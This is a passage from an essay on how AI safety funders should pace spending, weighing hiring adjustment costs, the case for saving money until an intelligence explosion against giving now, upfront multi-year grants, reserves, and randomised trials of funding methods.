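Hiring everyone in the first year costs $40 million more than spreading the hiring over five years, and gains 1,000 researcher-years, so it is the better of those two plans if v is above $40,000. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, that means a year of their work has to be worth more than $240,000. The two-year plan is better than both of the others when v is between $20,000 and $100,000. If adjustment costs were five times as high, all these thresholds for v would be five times as high.

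AI safety may also face a deadline, because research on how to control an AI system loses much of its value if it arrives after the system is in use. Suppose the work becomes worthless after two years. The slow plan would produce only 300 researcher-years by then, and the fast plan 1,000. But a deadline also leaves less time to recover the cost of hiring, so the fast plan's 700 extra researcher-years would cost $46 million, or about $66,000 each instead of $40,000. A near deadline therefore justifies spending quickly only if the work done before it is especially valuable, as people who expect dangerous AI soon generally believe.

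Growing quickly may also produce less work than the table assumes. If supervisors were so stretched that 500 newcomers each did only half a year's work in their first year, the fast plan would produce no more than the two-year plan. Its adjustment costs would be twice as high and it would require 250 more years of pay, so it would be worse however valuable the research was. Because AI safety is short of supervisors, rushing to hire beginners is much riskier than rushing to hire experienced researchers from AI companies.

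### The funders in a hurry

The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is spending quickly. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The estimate of its AI safety grants that looked too high compared with its health spending is therefore probably about right.

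Coefficient favours spending quickly, mainly because it thinks AI could transform the world within the next few years and because it wants organisations to be ready for the money that new donors may bring. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

The second reason is compatible with Freeman and Van Reenen's argument. If much more money is coming in 2028, growing quickly now makes the later jump smaller and the overall increase more gradual. But if the new donors give little, organisations will have expanded for funding that never came, as universities did when they built laboratories for NIH budgets that stopped rising.

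Jeff Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* also favoured giving early, because he expected money to become more plentiful. He calculated that a $100,000 donation would add 9% to the funding he was considering that year but only 1% the next. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late, since advocacy groups and research organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies.

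### The case for saving

In July 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson made the opposite case to large donors. Both work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they suggest that donors could multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing it with AI in mind, then spend most of it during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems speed up AI research and rapidly become far more capable.

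MacAskill and Davidson would accept an even larger surge later, because they expect AI workers to replace scarce human ones. An organisation that could start thousands of capable AI researchers in a day would have much lower adjustment costs than one that had to recruit and train people. MacAskill's main worry is that philanthropists may need to learn from real projects, one after another, and that more AI labour may not shorten this process. Both also acknowledge that donors' values may change while they wait, and they think the case for saving is much weaker for small donors.

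In August, Manifund, a platform that channels donations to projects, published a reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026). Carol N reported that MacAskill's draft had large donors giving about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommended 30% to 50%. For a donor with $1 billion, that means giving at least $300 million rather than $50 million. Manifund has an interest in donors giving sooner because it distributes donations itself, and Carol N half-jokingly suggests giving Manifund $100 million.

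Carol N's main objection is that future donors already own AI shares. If those shares rise tenfold, the saver will have ten times as much money, but so will everyone else who plans to give. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each 1% increase in a field's yearly funding does the same amount of good. A donation's effect then depends on its share of the total, and waiting is better only if:

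R > G

Here R is the factor by which the donor's money grows, and G is the factor by which the field's yearly funding grows. In Kaufman's example G is 9, so the donor would need a ninefold return in one year. Cheaper AI research does not help the saver in this model, because it lets every donor's money buy more.

The result for AI safety depends on what the new donors fund. Suppose AI shares rose tenfold and existing funders kept giving what they do now. By Nan Ransohoff's figures, the field's yearly funding would be about 11 times its 2026 level if it received 5% of the new donors' giving, and about 43 times if it received 20%. A saver whose money had grown tenfold would do roughly as much good as by giving now in the first case, and less than a quarter as much in the second. The saver could still do better by funding important work that the other donors ignored.

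Much of the disagreement is over the model's assumption that every year is equally important. A comment under Carol N's post quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz argues that by the time of an intelligence explosion, either humanity will have lost, or money will be abundant and the best opportunities will be gone. Carol N replied that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality. A donor who agrees may care less about preventing a catastrophe now and more about influencing what happens later.

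Donors also don't know how long they have before very advanced AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, recommends weighing both the probability of each scenario and how much good money could do in it. Suppose a donor sees a 30% chance that very advanced AI arrives by 2029 and a 70% chance that it comes later. Even if a dollar aimed at the early scenario would do two units of good should that scenario occur, and a dollar aimed at the later one only one unit, the early dollar's expected value would be 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the later dollar.

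*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a toy model to recommend spending 5% of the money each year for the first decade if advanced AI is about ten years away. MacAskill's figure works out at roughly 1.5% a year until the end of 2029, and Manifund's at 9% to 15%. But the toy model assumes money buys research instantly, so it leaves out adjustment costs.

Even giving away the cautious figure of 5% of the roughly $275 billion in Anthropic shares set aside or pledged would cause a surge in funding. It would release nearly $14 billion by the end of 2029, almost eight times the AI safety grants estimated for 2026, though much of it would go to other causes. Donors who follow MacAskill's advice would therefore still have to consider how quickly the field can grow.

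### Commit early, hire gradually

Adjustment costs depend on how quickly organisations hire rather than when donors promise the money, so a donor can give a group three years of funding at once and let it grow in steps. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. Part of the $1 billion committed in 2026 will therefore pay for work in later years.

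Congress sets the NIH budget one year at a time, so it cannot easily do the same. Private donors can also pay the whole sum upfront. This avoids a later fall in new grants and protects grantees if the donor's fortune collapses, as Sam Bankman-Fried's did. The evidence for this is mainly arithmetic, though the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's results suggest that long, secure support may also encourage bolder research.

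The best time for a funder to start paying grants upfront is during a surge. Suppose a funder with a steady $100 million a year makes four-year grants and pays them in instalments. Each year it pays $75 million on old grants and the first $25 million of $100 million in new ones. If it starts paying new grants in full upfront, it needs $175 million in the first year, $150 million in the second, $125 million in the third and $100 million a year after that. A temporary surge could cover this one-off cost of $150 million without leaving the funder with larger commitments afterwards. The NIH had no such surge when it expanded upfront payment in 2025.

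A funder that pays upfront cannot easily stop a failing project. One compromise is to pay into an independent account that releases each year's money unless the project misses conditions agreed at the start.

### Reserves and bridge grants

Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a "stabilization" payment to each grant. Universities would have to save this money and use it for bridge grants, which support researchers temporarily when funding levels off. This avoids the constraint of the annual budget because the university, not the NIH, holds the savings. They also suggest diverting part of the tax credits for company research into a fund that would keep support for basic research steady. They admit that the results of both ideas are hard to predict from current evidence.

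A private funder can keep its own reserve. Suppose a funder receives $1 billion a year and, for five years, spends $900 million and saves $100 million annually. If its income then falls to $600 million, it can spend $850 million, $750 million and $700 million over the next three years before its reserve runs out. Grantees face four cuts of no more than $100 million each instead of a single cut of $300 million. The reserve has to be in cash or other assets that will not fall along with AI shares.

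The reserve also delays $500 million of research, which may be unacceptable to a donor who thinks the next few years are decisive. Bridge grants, like the extra support that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives scientists it drops, cost less because they go only to people who lose their funding. An AI safety funder could promise every grantee six months' notice and keep funding them during that time, which would give most employees time to find other work.

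### What to buy with temporary money

Grants train scientists who later need grants themselves, and employing permanent staff scientists instead of some trainees would weaken this cycle. A National Academy of Sciences board recommended NIH programmes for staff scientists in 2005, and Alberts and colleagues later backed the idea. The reasoning is sound, but it does not show whether laboratories with more permanent staff do better research. Staff scientists also cost more than trainees, and those paid from grants lose their jobs when the grants end.

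Private donors could solve that last problem by endowing posts. If an endowment pays out 5% a year, a post that costs $200,000 a year needs $4 million. A donor who expects the crucial period to be short would do better to guarantee the post for five years, for $1 million, since most of the $4 million would still be unspent when that period ended.

Rented computing suits a temporary surge better than hiring does, because an organisation can cut it within weeks without dismissing anyone. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to consider larger computing budgets, and governments could fund more computing just as easily. The case for this rests mostly on common sense, and computing is useful only if there are enough researchers to design good experiments. Universities' debts after the doubling show that buying things is not always safer than hiring people. Coefficient also encourages higher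 salaries to compete for talented staff. Higher salaries may attract people from AI companies, but they are hard to reverse, and while experienced researchers remain scarce, much of the money will go to people already in the field.

More money also requires more people to assess grants. Freeman and Van Reenen recommended that agencies add programme officers, and both the NIH and the National Science Foundation had begun to do so by 2008. Coefficient is still short of grantmakers. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster decisions could save valuable time, but it is too early to know whether they lead to more bad grants.

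Sampat would pair any budget increase with experiments on how best to spend the money. He writes that the NIH budget has grown a thousandfold in real terms since the Second World War, while knowledge of how best to spend it has barely improved. He suggests randomised trials of peer review and points to the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation, a government office that tests new ways to pay for health care, as a possible model.

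Congress could pay for such trials, but a private funder could start one without anyone's approval. A fellowship could use a lottery to choose among applicants near its cutoff, then compare those who won the lottery with those who lost. That would measure the fellowship's effect better than following only its graduates. Because there are few AI safety grants, a trial might detect only large effects. Funders would also need outcomes they could measure within a year or two.

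Funders could test the effects of fast growth in the same way. Suppose a funder has 40 organisations that want to double in size. It could promise each the same total over three years, but randomly choose half to receive most of it in the first year, while the rest receive equal yearly amounts. Comparing staff turnover and research quality between the two groups would give funders some direct evidence of how much harm fast growth does.
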